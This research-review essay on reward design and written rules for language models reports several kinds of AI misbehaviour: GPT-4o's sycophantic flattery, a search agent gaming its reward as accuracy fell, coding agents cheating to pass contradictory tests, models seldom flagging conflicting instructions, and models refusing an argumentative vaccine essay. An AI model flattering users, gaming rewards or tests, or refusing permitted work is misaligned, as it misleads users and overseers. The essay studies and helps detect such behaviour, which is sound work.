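A language model first learns to predict text, in a stage called pretraining. Later, in reinforcement learning, the model writes answers to a prompt, several reward signals score each answer, and training makes the higher-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists some of the qualities the company considers, including correctness, helpfulness, safety, users' approval and agreement with its written rules for model behaviour. OpenAI says that the choice of signals and their relative weights shape the behaviour that training produces. The company also describes a failed update, which shows how hard that behaviour can be to predict.

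### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The company changed the model's standing instructions on 27 April to reduce the harm, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

The update combined several changes that had looked beneficial individually. One was an additional reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened the influence of its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. User ratings can favour agreeable answers, so the new signal probably made the sycophancy worse.

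A signal can lose influence in this way even if nobody lowers its weight. Suppose a user asks about a poor business plan. A candid answer scores 0.8 on the primary signal and 0.5 on predicted user ratings, while a flattering answer scores 0.6 and 0.9. If the primary signal has a weight of 1 and the ratings have a weight of w, the totals are 0.8 + 0.5w for the candid answer and 0.6 + 0.9w for the flattering one, so the flattering answer scores higher whenever w is above 0.5. These numbers are invented because OpenAI has not published its weights.

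Before release, offline evaluations (which run a model on fixed sets of questions) showed no problems, and the small group of users who tried the new version in an A/B test seemed to like it. Some expert testers said the model's behaviour felt slightly off, but they did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and no evaluation measured it. OpenAI released the update because of the positive user results and later called this the wrong decision.

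The A/B test was also less independent of the new reward signal than it appeared. Its measures included thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of feedback that the signal trained the model to earn, so a model that had learned to flatter would probably do well on the test.

OpenAI responded by adding sycophancy evaluations to its release process and committing to block a release over behaviour or personality problems, even when A/B test results look good. It also decided to give more weight to hands-on testing and planned an optional early testing phase for some users.

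The company's first statement, reposted as *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. The fuller account is more specific but is still an "early assessment". It doesn't report a training run without the new signal, and it mentions that ChatGPT's memory of past conversations sometimes made the effect worse. The episode is good evidence that changes tested separately can interact badly, but weaker evidence that the ratings signal was the main cause.

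### What normalising a summed reward hides

The training method can also change how much each signal counts. In group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a common method, the model writes a group of answers to the same prompt. To get each answer's advantage, GRPO adds up the answer's scores, subtracts the group's average total, and divides by the standard deviation of the group's totals, a measure of how spread out they are. Training makes answers with positive advantages more likely and answers with negative ones less likely.

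Suppose two answers are scored on two goals, each worth one point. If the answers score 0 and 1, their average is 0.5 and their standard deviation is about 0.71, so their advantages are −0.71 and 0.71. If they score 0 and 2, the average is 1 and the standard deviation is about 1.41, so the advantages are again −0.71 and 0.71. Training here reinforces an answer that meets both goals no more than one that meets a single goal.

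With only two answers, any difference in score produces these advantages, even one as small as 0 versus 0.01. Larger groups preserve more information, but totals of (0, 0, 0, 1) and (0, 0, 0, 2) still give identical advantages. Adding the scores also loses information. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on image captioning, proves that answers with the same weighted total get the same advantage, whatever mix of goals they meet.

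Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *GDPO*, propose normalising each reward separately within the group and then adding the results. A further normalisation across the whole training batch keeps the numbers in a stable range. Before that last step, the two methods compare as follows:

| First answer meets | Second answer meets | Advantages with GRPO | Advantages with GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither goal | One goal | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
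| Neither goal | Both goals | −0.71, 0.71 | −1.41, 1.41 |
| One goal | Both goals | −0.71, 0.71 | −0.71, 0.71 |
| Only the first goal | Only the second goal | 0, 0 | 0, 0 |

The last row matters most for finding conflicts. If every answer meets exactly one of two equally weighted goals, both methods give every answer an advantage of zero. For example, suppose two of three answers meet the first goal and the other meets the second. GDPO's normalised scores are (0.58, 0.58, −1.15) for the first goal and (−0.58, −0.58, 1.15) for the second, so they cancel out, although Liu and colleagues suggest that GDPO would give these answers non-zero advantages.

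Normalising each reward separately also gives the goals relative weights that nobody set. If a share p of the answers in a large group meets a goal, the normalised scores of answers that meet it and answers that miss it differ by 1/√(p(1 − p)). The gap is 2 if half of the answers meet the goal and about 3.3 if nine in ten do. The effective weight of each goal therefore depends on how often the model already meets it, and changes as the model learns.

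### How well separate normalisation works

Liu and colleagues first trained small models to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for the right format. Over five runs, the smaller model averaged 32.8% accuracy and 80.7% correct formatting with GDPO, compared with 30.2% and 76.3% with GRPO. They also tried a simpler remedy, removing GRPO's division by the standard deviation, but the model then produced no correctly formatted answers.

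They also trained models to solve mathematics problems in at most 4,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The results on the AIME competition show the trade-off between the two goals:

| Model | Accuracy: before, GRPO, GDPO | Answers over the limit: before, GRPO, GDPO |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | 29.8%, 23.1%, 29.4% | 91.5%, 10.8%, 6.5% |
| DeepSeek-R1-7B | 55.4%, 50.2%, 53.1% | 85.6%, 2.1%, 0.2% |
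| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 63.7%, 54.6%, 56.9% | 71.3%, 2.5%, 0.1% |

GDPO lost less accuracy than GRPO and kept more answers within the limit, but all three models were still less accurate on AIME than before training. Across five mathematics tests and three models, GDPO had fewer overlong answers in all 15 comparisons. Its accuracy was higher in ten, lower in four and the same in one.

An outside comparison found a smaller benefit from GDPO. Hu, Jing and colleagues (2026), in *CorrGRPO*, trained four sizes of coding model on seven rewards. GDPO's average score over four tests was almost the same as GRPO's for the three smaller models and 1.6 points higher for the largest. They were testing GDPO as a rival to their own method, which keeps the summed reward but divides it by a number that depends on the correlations between the rewards instead of their scales. Their method had the highest average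 score at every size.

Verma (2026), in *Practical Lessons from Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, reports that separate normalisation failed in four versions of a search agent, a language model that looks up information before answering. Verma argues that the agent's rewards for accuracy, use of evidence and low cost were correlated, and that giving them all the same spread diluted the accuracy signal. But one version crashed and another ran out of memory, so the four failures are weak evidence against the method itself. *Scaling Retrieval-Augmented Reasoning with Parallel Search and Explicit Merging* (2026) describes another search agent trained with GDPO, but that choice alone doesn't show that a summed reward would have done worse.

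### A reward of 0.50 while accuracy fell

Verma's search agent had already gone wrong with an ordinary weighted sum. Its reward had five parts:

- points for an answer whose words overlapped with the correct one (the F1 score, here between 0 and 1)
- points for using the retrieved text in the answer
- a penalty for each search
- a penalty for repeated searches
- a penalty for badly formed requests to the search tool

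After 500 training steps, the agent answered about 26.8% of held-out questions exactly right. By step 1,000 its reward was about 0.50, but accuracy had fallen to 19.9%. Training collapsed at step 1,302, when the answers became very long. Verma doubled the maximum length, and training collapsed again at step 1,416.

Verma concludes that the fault lay in the structure of the reward and not in its weights. In a sum, the agent earns points for good behaviour whether or not its answer is right, so it can always find some points that don't require accuracy. Changing the weights, on this view, only changes which points it collects. The proposed repair is a gate that makes the behavioural terms depend on accuracy:

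reward = F1 + F1 × σ(F1) × (behavioural terms)

Here σ is the logistic function, which rises from 0.5 when F1 is 0 to about 0.73 when F1 is 1. A completely wrong answer now receives no reward for good behaviour.

### Whether the form of the reward was at fault

The argument is partly right. When answers are either right or wrong, small enough weights on the behavioural terms can protect accuracy, provided the group contains a right answer. For example, if a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong answer earns 0, and the behavioural terms can differ by at most 0.5 points in total, every right answer scores higher than every wrong one.

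Weights are less useful when every answer in a group is wrong, because the rewards then differ only by behaviour. GRPO's normalisation divides by the standard deviation of the group's rewards, so lowering the behavioural weight doesn't help at all. If two of four wrong answers use the retrieved text and two don't, their advantages are 0.87 and −0.87 whether the weight is 1 or 0.01. A gate removes this incentive. However, Verma had earlier dropped the division by the standard deviation from this agent's training, so this effect may not explain the collapse.

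Even with the gate, the agent can trade accuracy for behavioural points when answers can be partly right, so the sizes of the behavioural terms still matter. An answer with an F1 score of 0.5 and behavioural terms worth 0.8 gets 0.5 + 0.31 × 0.8, or about 0.75. A more accurate answer, with an F1 score of 0.6 and no behavioural points, gets 0.6.

Gating also removes penalties from wrong answers. An agent that makes a dozen repeated searches and gets the answer completely wrong scores the same as one that fails after a single search. Elsewhere in the book, Verma recommends always applying penalties for bad formatting, unsafe actions and loops, which is hard to reconcile with gating the penalty for malformed requests.

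Verma's experiments support gating but don't rule out a better set of weights for the plain sum. In a later test, an agent trained without the gate did worse than the gated one but did not collapse. Another test used a constant gate, which amounts to a plain sum with different weights, and gave the worst result of the four changes to the reward's structure. That test covered only one alternative set of weights, and none of the listed tests covered a range of weights for the original sum.

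The measurements are also noisy. The project's early tests used about 36 questions from each dataset. If both accuracy figures came from tests of that size on the six datasets in Verma's results, the 6.9-point fall would be about 1.7 standard errors, and chance could explain part of it. Verma calculates that, given the typical variation between training runs, a team needs 16 runs of each version to confirm a five-point difference.

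#### Evidence from other models

Liu and colleagues offer a better test because they changed both the weight and the form of a reward. While training the 7-billion-parameter model, they lowered the weight on their length reward from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The first two reductions had little effect on the share of answers that exceeded the length limit, and only the reduction to 0.25 clearly raised it. Their explanation is that the model can shorten its answers much more easily than it can improve its mathematics.

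They then gave the length reward only when the answer was correct. With GDPO, this condition raised accuracy on AIME from 53.1% to 57.7%, above the model's 55.4% before training. The share of answers over the length limit rose from 0.2% to 12.3%, still far below the original 85.6%. Changing the weight also had more predictable effects under this condition. This is good evidence that the form of a reward can matter more than moderate changes to its weight, though a weight well below 0.25 might also have recovered some of the accuracy.

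*What Does Post-Training Change in Multilingual Reasoning?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compares reward formulas for a model that should solve mathematics problems in the user's language. The additive reward gives 0.7 points for a correct answer and up to 0.3 for the right language. A correct answer in English therefore scores higher than a wrong answer in the right language, but the wrong answer still earns points. A model that always used the right language and solved 10% of the problems would get 73% of its points from wrong answers.

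The researchers trained the model with this sum for 200 steps, then switched to a gated version that gave wrong answers nothing. A second model received a reward for correctness alone. On questions in five languages other than English, the results were:

| Reward | Correct | In the right language | Correct, in the right language and finished |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness only | 60.5% | 8.7% | 5.0% |
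| Sum, then gate | 60.1% | 99.8% | 60.0% |

The language goal barely reduced accuracy, so there was little sign of a trade-off between the two goals. But the study doesn't isolate the effect of the gate, because the gated phase continued from the additive one and also used larger batches and a lower limit on answer length.

*SAIL-RL* (2025) reports that a model that reasons about images scored 49.4 on one mathematics test when its rewards were multiplied, compared with 46.1 when they were added. *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs* (2026) shows that multiplying rewards of 0 or 1 has the same effect as a gate. With continuous rewards, however, gates that opened abruptly at a threshold performed worse than multiplication in that study and made answers too short.

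Gating therefore makes sense when meeting one goal is worthless without meeting another, such as when an answer is short but wrong. It works badly when the model almost never meets the required goal, because nearly every reward is then zero and the model has almost nothing to learn from. Verma acknowledges this limit and suggests training the model on examples first or giving partial credit.

### Finding the weight at which the best choice changes

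A designer can test a weighted sum before training by finding the weight at which the action with the highest total reward changes. In an example from *IncentRL* (Wu, Kang and Yin, 2026), an agent chooses once between two actions. Its reward is the task return minus β times a penalty, which measures how far the action's likely outcomes are from those the designer prefers.

The preferred outcomes are a 75% chance of the first result and a 25% chance of the second. One action produces exactly these chances, so its cost is zero, but it earns no task return. The other earns a return of 1 and always produces the second result. Its cost is the natural logarithm of 1/0.25, or log 4, which is about 1.39. The two actions score equally when:

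1 − β log 4 = 0

This gives β = 1/log 4, or about 0.72. The agent should complete the task below that weight and give up the whole task return to satisfy the preference above it. In general, this switching weight is the difference in return divided by the difference in cost. For the business plan, the candid answer leads by 0.2 on the primary signal and trails by 0.4 on user ratings, so the switching weight is 0.5.

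The calculation is easy and shows how close the chosen weight is to a change in behaviour. It becomes harder when an agent takes many actions in a row. Wu and colleagues prove that the best behaviour stays the same if β is smaller than Δ(1 − γ)/C, where Δ is the smallest advantage in long-term return that the best action has over any alternative, C is the highest possible preference cost per step, and γ is the discount factor applied at each step. With Δ = 1, C = log 4 and γ = 0.99, the guarantee covers only weights below about 0.007, though a larger weight might still be safe. Designers also seldom know Δ before training.

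The switching weight can be used to compare the listed options, but not to predict what training will find. Suppose user ratings have a weight of 0.3, below the switching weight of 0.5. During training, the model produces a third answer, which mentions the plan's problems but opens with lavish praise. It scores 0.78 on the primary signal and 0.7 on user ratings, for a total of 0.99, compared with 0.95 for the candid answer. The third answer beats the candid one at any weight above 0.1, but nobody could have calculated that threshold without first thinking of the answer.

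The scores can also change. Wu and colleagues assume in their proofs that the preferred outcomes and each action's likely outcomes stay fixed, so the proofs don't cover a system that learns either during training. A company that keeps updating its model of user ratings would have to recalculate the switching weights after each update.

### Rescoring saved outputs

Another check uses outputs that a model has already produced. If the designer saved each output's score on every objective, a program can recalculate the totals under different weights in seconds. The designer can then see which outputs rank highest, and a person can judge whether they should, as in the comparisons of driving rewards with human preferences.

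*GRACE-DS* (Tsymbalov, Epifanov and colleagues, 2026) examines 3,360 saved trajectories, which are complete records of language-model agents building prediction models from tables of data. The standard reward gives a weight of 0.55 to predictive performance, 0.30 to code quality and good process, and 0.15 to planning. The researchers recalculated the reward for the working steps under other weights and compared it with the quality of each agent's final predictions on hidden data.

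Within each task, the average rank correlation between reward and quality was 0.18 with the standard weights. Swapping the weights on performance and code lowered it to 0.13, and it ranged from 0.05 to 0.24 across all the weightings. None of these weightings made the reward a good guide to quality, which suggests that a designer should look for different objectives before adjusting the weights further.

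Rescoring also showed a mismatch between the reward and its purpose. Under the swapped weights, agents instructed to maximise the reward received 0.02 to 0.03 more reward than comparable agents, but their final quality was 0.04 to 0.05 lower.

Tsymbalov and colleagues separately ran new agents under 15 sets of weights, with 120 attempts for each set. Average quality ranged from 0.50 to 0.55, and they could not distinguish the results of any alternative from those of the standard weights. This doesn't show that the weights would be harmless in training, because the agents responded to prompts and feedback but their parameters never changed, so they could not gradually learn to exploit a particular weighting.

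In a case like GPT-4o, a team could rescore old answers with the ratings signal before adding it, then read those that rose most in the ranking. If many were flattering, the team would have a warning before any training. OpenAI doesn't mention such a check. The check would have depended on readers noticing the flattery, for which there was no specific evaluation.

The designer can use the same records to check whether a reward needs a gate. A program can add up the points that wrong answers receive under each formula and count the groups in which every answer is wrong. If there are many such groups, a plain sum would often train only behaviour, and a strict gate would often give no signal.

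Rescoring's main weakness is that it covers only what the earlier model did. If a bad kind of answer occurs once in 10,000 outputs, a random sample of 3,360 has about a 71% chance of containing none. Training could still make that answer common if it scores well. At step 500, the reward of Verma's agent was rising and its accuracy had not yet fallen, so outputs saved then might not have shown that accuracy would decline by step 1,000. A team can reduce this risk by doing a pilot run with the new reward, rescoring fresh outputs at intervals, and measuring accuracy separately from the total reward.

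## Written rules and tests for language models

Much of what a developer wants from a language model is easier to describe in words than to score. OpenAI and Anthropic publish long documents about how their models should behave, with rules on honesty, safety, tone and whose instructions to follow. These documents are part of the specification, and their rules can conflict just as reward signals can.

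*Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models* (Zhang, Sleight and colleagues, 2025) describes several ways written rules shape training. In constitutional AI, a model criticises and rewrites its own answers using written principles, and its judgements about which answers best follow them provide a reward. Rule-based rewards split the rules into yes-or-no questions, such as whether an answer contains profanity, and feed the results into the reward. Deliberative alignment teaches a model to reason through the safety rules before it answers. If two rules require opposite responses to the same request, any of these methods can train the model inconsistently.

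### How OpenAI ranks its rules

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) gives every rule and instruction an authority level. When two of them conflict, the one with more authority wins.

| Level | Where it comes from | What can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The Model Spec | Nothing |
| System | OpenAI, in the Model Spec or in messages to the model | Root rules and OpenAI's own system messages |
| Developer | Companies that build products on the model, plus some defaults | Root and system rules; developers can change the defaults |
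| User | People who use the product, plus some defaults | Any higher level; users can change the defaults by asking explicitly |
| Guideline | The Model Spec | Any higher level, even by implication |

A user who asks the model to talk like a realistic pirate implicitly overrides the guideline against swearing. Web pages, quoted text and the output of other programs have no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it.

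The ranking settles many conflicts in advance. If a developer restricts a chatbot to cooking and a user asks about tax, the chatbot should follow the developer's instruction. If two messages at the same level conflict, it should follow the later one. But the rules in the Model Spec have no such order, so two user-level defaults can conflict with nothing to decide between them. If two root rules conflict, the model should do nothing, but doing nothing breaks any rule that requires an action.

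*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, 2026) describes the Model Spec as a target for both training and evaluation. OpenAI aims to make the rules fully consistent with one another and to point out likely conflicts in the text. For example, the Model Spec resolves the conflict between honesty and warmth by allowing politeness but not white lies.

### Disagreement between models as a warning sign

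If two rules conflict, models trained on them may resolve the conflict differently. Zhang and colleagues used this idea to look for faults in the Model Spec. They drew 150,000 random pairs from a list of 3,307 values, such as "diplomatic cooperation", that Claude models had expressed in real conversations. Three language models then wrote requests that set the two values in each pair against each other, including versions in which the user clearly favours one value. This produced more than 410,000 usable requests.

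In one example, a user asks a model for a paragraph telling a company's board that moving to the cloud will definitely cut IT costs by 50%, with no caveats. The model can't follow that instruction and also give the board sound advice.

Twelve models answered the requests: five from Anthropic, five from OpenAI, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and xAI's Grok 4. An automated process scored every answer on each value from 0 (strongly opposes it) to 6 (strongly favours it). The researchers calculated the standard deviation of the models' scores on each of the two values and used the larger one as the measure of disagreement. If five models score 1, 1, 2, 5 and 6 on one value, the standard deviation is about 2.1, above the threshold of 1.5. In a varied subset of about 300,000 requests, most of the models disagreed on more than 70,000.

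The next step tested whether disagreement pointed to faults in the text. Three language models read the Model Spec and judged whether the answers from OpenAI's five models complied with it. The majority verdict was final, and a verdict of "ambiguous" counted as a failure. Each row below covers 1,000 requests.

| Requests | All five models comply | At least one fails | All five fail |
|---|---|---|---|
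| Random sample | 76.1% | 23.9% | 1.1% |
| High disagreement among all 12 models | 39.3% | 60.7% | 3.6% |
| High disagreement among OpenAI's models | 17.9% | 82.1% | 5.1% |

The last column matters most because when five models give very different answers, at least one would probably be acceptable. If all five fail, perhaps no answer could comply. The researchers also grouped requests by how much OpenAI's models disagreed. All five failed on 0.7% of the requests with the least disagreement and 9.7% of those with the most.

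Reading these cases revealed several kinds of fault. Some requests were for information that could be dangerous but could also serve legitimate research. Answering broke safety rules, and refusing broke the rule to assume good intentions. Zhang and colleagues call this a contradiction, but they show only that the answers they collected failed, and a more careful partial answer might have passed.

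In other cases, the rules were vaguely worded. When two models were asked about charging different prices in richer and poorer regions, one model's answer emphasized fairness and the other's emphasized the market. The judges decided that both had broken the rule to take an objective point of view, but it isn't clear what an objective answer would have been.

The judges often interpreted the rules differently. Any two agreed on only 68% to 77% of answers. In one case, a parent asked for a home-school science curriculum without evolution or climate change. OpenAI's o3 passed the answer because it contained nothing false, while Claude 4 Sonnet failed it because it left out well-established science. Such disagreements help the people who write the rules find sentences that need clarifying.

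### Why disagreement can mislead

In *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026) object that models can disagree for reasons unrelated to the text. The models may differ in ability or training, and outsiders don't know which version of the Model Spec OpenAI used for a given model. OpenAI says that training can lag behind the document or accidentally teach behaviour that breaks it, as happened with the sycophantic GPT-4o update. When OpenAI tested six of its models against the Model Spec, compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking. Some of the failures Zhang and colleagues counted must therefore come from the models rather than the text.

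Still, the models tend to fail on the same requests. Among the requests that most divided OpenAI's models, all five complied on 17.9% and all five failed on 5.1%. If the models failed independently, they would all fail together on at most about 0.2%, given the 17.9% figure. A fault in the rules could explain the difference, but so could similar training or strict judges.

The opposite error is also possible, because a fault can go unnoticed when models with the same habits agree. All of OpenAI's models refused to write an essay arguing that vaccines do more harm than good. According to Zhang and colleagues, the refusals seem to follow from rules about factual accuracy but violate others that allow any topic and any point of view. The compliance check detected this problem, but the disagreement score did not.

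Requests that force a choice may also exaggerate the conflict. In *Mind the Gap*, Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues (2026) asked 24 models to choose between pairs of values but also let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". The share of neutral answers ranged from 48% to 100% across models. The problem is smaller in the stress test, where models could write any response, including a compromise. But its requests were designed to make compromise difficult, and real users may seldom ask anything like them.

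### Auditing the text itself

Xie and colleagues avoid these problems by checking the document instead of the models. Their system, VeriSpec, looks for pairs of rules that no single answer could satisfy. They applied it to the version of the Model Spec that OpenAI released on 18 August 2026, which has the same five authority levels.

A language model first split the document into 405 rules. Each rule has an authority level, a condition for when it applies, and a requirement the answer must meet. VeriSpec also attaches to each rule any examples, exceptions or guidance from elsewhere in the document that affect how to read it. The researchers replaced the names of companies and models in the text because language models often refused to analyse the original.

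Comparing every rule with every other would take more than 80,000 checks, nearly all of them between unrelated rules. VeriSpec instead sorts the rules into 45 topics, such as following an output format, and groups those that share a topic and an authority level. Merging small groups left 32 groups of 5 to 26 rules. VeriSpec doesn't compare rules from different levels because the ranking already determines which one takes precedence.

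Two rules i and j are inconsistent, by the researchers' definition, if there is a situation s for which:

Aᵢ = Aⱼ, Pᵢ(s) and Pⱼ(s) hold, and no answer satisfies both Qᵢ(s) and Qⱼ(s)

Here A is a rule's authority level, P is its condition and Q is its requirement, all read with the attached context. This is a contradiction in the same sense as in the first section, but limited to rules with equal authority.

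The language model Claude Opus 5 then examined each group. To report a conflict, it had to describe a concrete situation, explain why both rules applied, argue that no answer could satisfy both, and show that the context didn't resolve the conflict. The situation is a witness, meaning a specific example that a human reviewer can check.

#### Preserving code or making it run

One of the conflicts involves two user-level rules: a model asked to transform a piece of text should not change anything else in it, and code the model generates for someone to use should typically run without syntax errors.

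Suppose a user pastes in a Python function that lacks a colon at the end of its first line. The user asks for explanatory comments and wants only the code back. The model has at least three options:

| Answer | Changes only what the user asked for | Code runs | Returns only code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add the comments | Yes | No | Yes |
| Add the comments and the colon | No | Yes | Yes |
| Add the comments, then explain the error below the code | Yes | No | No |

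None of these meets every requirement. Both rules are sensible, but they appear in different sections of the document, so a person editing either section could easily miss the conflict.

The two rules may not strictly contradict each other, though. The second rule includes the word "typically", which could allow an exception for code that was already broken. The model could also mention the missing colon in one of the comments that the user requested. The code still wouldn't run, but the user would know why. Xie and colleagues argue that the document doesn't specify which rule takes priority. OpenAI could add a sentence that does.

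#### Thirteen candidates and five conflicts

VeriSpec examined each group five times and produced 13 different candidates. Two reviewers checked them and accepted five, a precision of 38.5%. Besides the code example, these were:

- **Legal omissions.** The model must obey local law and must tell users when it leaves something out for legal reasons. A law could forbid it to admit the omission.
- **Fiction.** The model should say clearly that slavery is wrong, but it should also help with creative writing without imposing a viewpoint. A user asks for a fictional monologue in favour of slavery.
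- **Translation.** The model should point out false premises, but should add no comments when a program will read its output. A developer wants an automatic translation of a sentence that gives Canberra as the capital of New Zealand.
- **Reassurance.** The model may be polite about sensitive personal matters but must not flatter. A user who has put their child at risk asks the model to say they are not a bad mother.

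Clarifying one rule can leave its conflict with another in place, as in the translation case. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026), the August update had just clarified how models should handle false premises.

The reassurance case fits the definition poorly. The first rule only permits politeness, so a model can satisfy both rules by declining to reassure the user, though the wording may still confuse a reader. Without this case, precision would fall to 4 in 13, or 31%.

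None of the accepted conflicts came from the root or guideline levels, although these levels contain 298 of the 405 rules. This may be because the Model Spec already has instructions for when root rules conflict and allows context to override guidelines.

The researchers compared VeriSpec with simpler methods that used the same language model and the same number of attempts:

| Method | Reported | Accepted | Precision | Cost per accepted conflict |
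|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the whole document | 9 | 0 | 0% | – |
| One prompt with the whole document | 16 | 0 | 0% | – |
| Section by section, original text | 10 | 1 | 10% | $58.64 |
| Section by section, extracted rules | 8 | 1 | 12.5% | $63.94 |
| VeriSpec's groups, no witness or argument required | 221 | 3 | 1.4% | $15.82 |
| VeriSpec | 13 | 5 | 38.5% | $11.12 |

The section-by-section methods found only the legal conflict, whose two rules are in the same section. Finding the rest required grouping by topic. Requiring a witness and supporting arguments mainly reduced false alarms. Without this requirement, reviewers had to read about 74 reports for each real conflict, compared with fewer than three for VeriSpec. Most false alarms came from overlooking an exception or example elsewhere in the document. The false alarms in CACTUS had a similar cause.

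Nobody has a complete list of the conflicts, so the number that VeriSpec missed is unknown. The researchers report that new candidates stopped appearing by the fifth attempt, but repeating a method doesn't uncover conflicts that the method can't detect. VeriSpec can't find a conflict between rules that it put in different groups. Its definition of a conflict also covers only pairs of rules, so it would miss three-way contradictions like the one in the bank's requests. OpenAI responded positively to the five reports and began discussing them internally.

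VeriSpec also relies on a language model's argument, rather than a proof, that no answer can satisfy both rules. Xie and colleagues chose this approach because translating the rules into logic can blur the difference between "may", "should" and "must". Proofs are more practical for computer code because its requirements are more exact.

### Tests that contradict a coding task

A coding task usually has a written description and tests that the program should pass. In reinforcement learning, the reward often depends on those tests. If a test contradicts the description, training rewards the model for ignoring the description. Coding agents that face such a task often cheat to pass the tests instead of reporting the problem.

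In *SpecGuard*, Biyani and Dvijotham (2026) present a way to find these contradictions before an agent starts work. In one of their examples, the description requires a function to write every year with four digits, so year 1 should become "0001". A faulty test expects "001". SpecGuard handles the task in four steps:

1. A language model reads the description and the existing code, but not the tests. It writes the intended behaviour as a short program in Lean, a language in which a computer can check proofs. This program adds zeros until the year has four digits.
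2. The same model, working separately, translates the tests into Lean. One of them requires "001" for year 1.
3. A third step connects the two. It gives the program the input from the test, year 1, and gets "0001".
4. Lean checks that the two results differ. Any function that behaves like the program must therefore fail the test.

The language model must not have access to the tests in the first step, because it might copy a faulty test into its account of the intended behaviour. If the last step succeeds, it produces a certificate proving that no implementation f satisfies both translations, Spec(f) and Test(f). Anyone can recheck the certificate without trusting the language model.

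#### How often SpecGuard finds a contradiction

Biyani and Dvijotham used 349 tasks from SWE-bench, a collection of real problems in open-source software. They altered a test in each task so that it contradicted the task's description, and kept the original tasks to measure false alarms. They also asked GPT-5.6 Sol to judge the tasks directly and took the majority of five verdicts.

| Method | Detected | Certified | Missed | Inconclusive | False alarms |
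|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SpecGuard, GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.0% | 51.1% | 8.1% | 34.9% | 6.0% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Opus 5 | 70.5% | 47.0% | 4.3% | 25.2% | 3.4% |
| SpecGuard, Claude Fable 5 | 72.8% | 49.6% | 6.6% | 20.6% | 4.0% |
| SpecGuard, Kimi K3 | 58.5% | 47.9% | 8.6% | 33.0% | 12.0% |
| Direct judgement, GPT-5.6 Sol | 60.2% | – | 39.8% | 0% | 2.3% |

"Detected" includes the certified cases and some where running the Lean program revealed a disagreement without a full proof. "Missed" means the method wrongly reported no conflict.

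With GPT-5.6 Sol, SpecGuard detected no more conflicts than direct judgement, but it wrongly reported "no conflict" for far fewer of them. It marked a third of the tasks inconclusive, while direct judgement always gave an answer. This is still an improvement, because a designer can have a person review an inconclusive task, whereas a wrong "no conflict" lets the conflict into training unreviewed.

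The value of a warning also depends on how common faulty tasks are. Suppose 100 of 2,000 training tasks contain a contradiction. At GPT-5.6 Sol's rates, SpecGuard would correctly flag 57 of them and wrongly flag 114 of the other 1,900, so only a third of the warnings would be right. If the designer also held back tasks with inconclusive results, the check would catch about 92 of the 100 but would hold back roughly 456 sound ones. Losing that many may be acceptable if tasks are plentiful. The check costs only about $0.26 per task.

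The researchers also collected 22 real conflicts that people had reported on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. SpecGuard detected nine of them and certified eight of those nine. It wrongly cleared one conflict and found the other 12 inconclusive. The 36% it certified is a lower share than on the altered tasks, though 22 cases are too few for a precise comparison. The sample also contains only conflicts that somebody had already noticed.

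#### What the certificate leaves open

Lean proves that the two translations contradict each other, but it can't prove that they mean the same as the original description and tests. An expert checked 60 certificates and judged 52 faithful, two weak and six spurious. The 52 included all 30 from the two Claude models and 22 of the 30 from GPT-5.6 Sol and Kimi K3.

One certificate involved a test that wrongly expected an error message. The Lean translation could not represent errors, so the connecting step treated the test as failed. The conclusion was correct, but the proof did not depend on what the test required.

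A second problem is that the Lean program gives one result for each input, even where the description allows several. In 51 of the 349 tasks, the altered test concerned behaviour that the description never mentions. The researchers acknowledge that "inconclusive" would be the right verdict on these tasks, but SpecGuard with GPT-5.6 Sol issued certificates in 32% of its runs on them. These certificates make up about 9% of all those it issued. The model may have inferred the intended behaviour correctly from the existing code, but in that case the test contradicts the model's inference, not the description.

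A verdict of "no conflict" is weaker still, since it doesn't prove that any program could satisfy both the description and the tests. SpecGuard also assumes that the description is right. If the description is wrong and the tests are right, the certificate is still valid, but a designer who trusts the description will change the tests by mistake.

### Which instruction a model follows

If nobody finds a contradiction between two requirements, which one is followed depends on the model. *When Specifications Conflict* (Wang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) measured this by giving models two incompatible descriptions of the same task. For example, one description might define a function as 3x + 2 and the other as 3x + 5. When the model is asked for the function's value at x = 4, an answer of 14 or 17 shows which description it followed. The researchers swapped the order and format of the descriptions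 so that neither order nor format could explain the result.

Across 550 mathematical conflicts, models followed formulas over plain prose in 87% of the answers that matched one of the two descriptions. They followed formulas over worked examples in 93%, and prose over examples in 78%. A designer who explains a rule in prose and then gives a contradictory formula should therefore expect models to follow the formula, even if the prose is correct.

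For code, models differed much more in whether they followed the documentation or the tests. Wang and colleagues created 67 small programming tasks in which the documentation described one behaviour and the tests required another. Gemma-3-4B, a small model, followed the tests in 16.5% of cases, while Claude Opus 4.8 did so in 97.1% and Kimi K3 in 94.0%. Because the most capable models generally followed the tests, comparing two of them would seldom reveal the contradiction. This supports the objection that shared tendencies can hide a fault.

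The researchers also took 166 real drug-label rules about kidney function or minimum age and paired each with an altered version. All nine models also tended to pick the stricter rule here, in 52% to 87% of cases, whether or not it was the real one. This caution may be sensible, but it does not show which rule is right.

The models also seldom pointed out the conflict. When a revised prompt explicitly allowed the answer "uncertain", DeepSeek-V4 chose it in about 6% of trials and GPT-5-nano in about 17%. The experiment covered only two models, and it studied prompts, not training. But it suggests designers can't rely on models to report contradictory instructions, even when the prompt allows it.

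### When breaking a rule earns more reward

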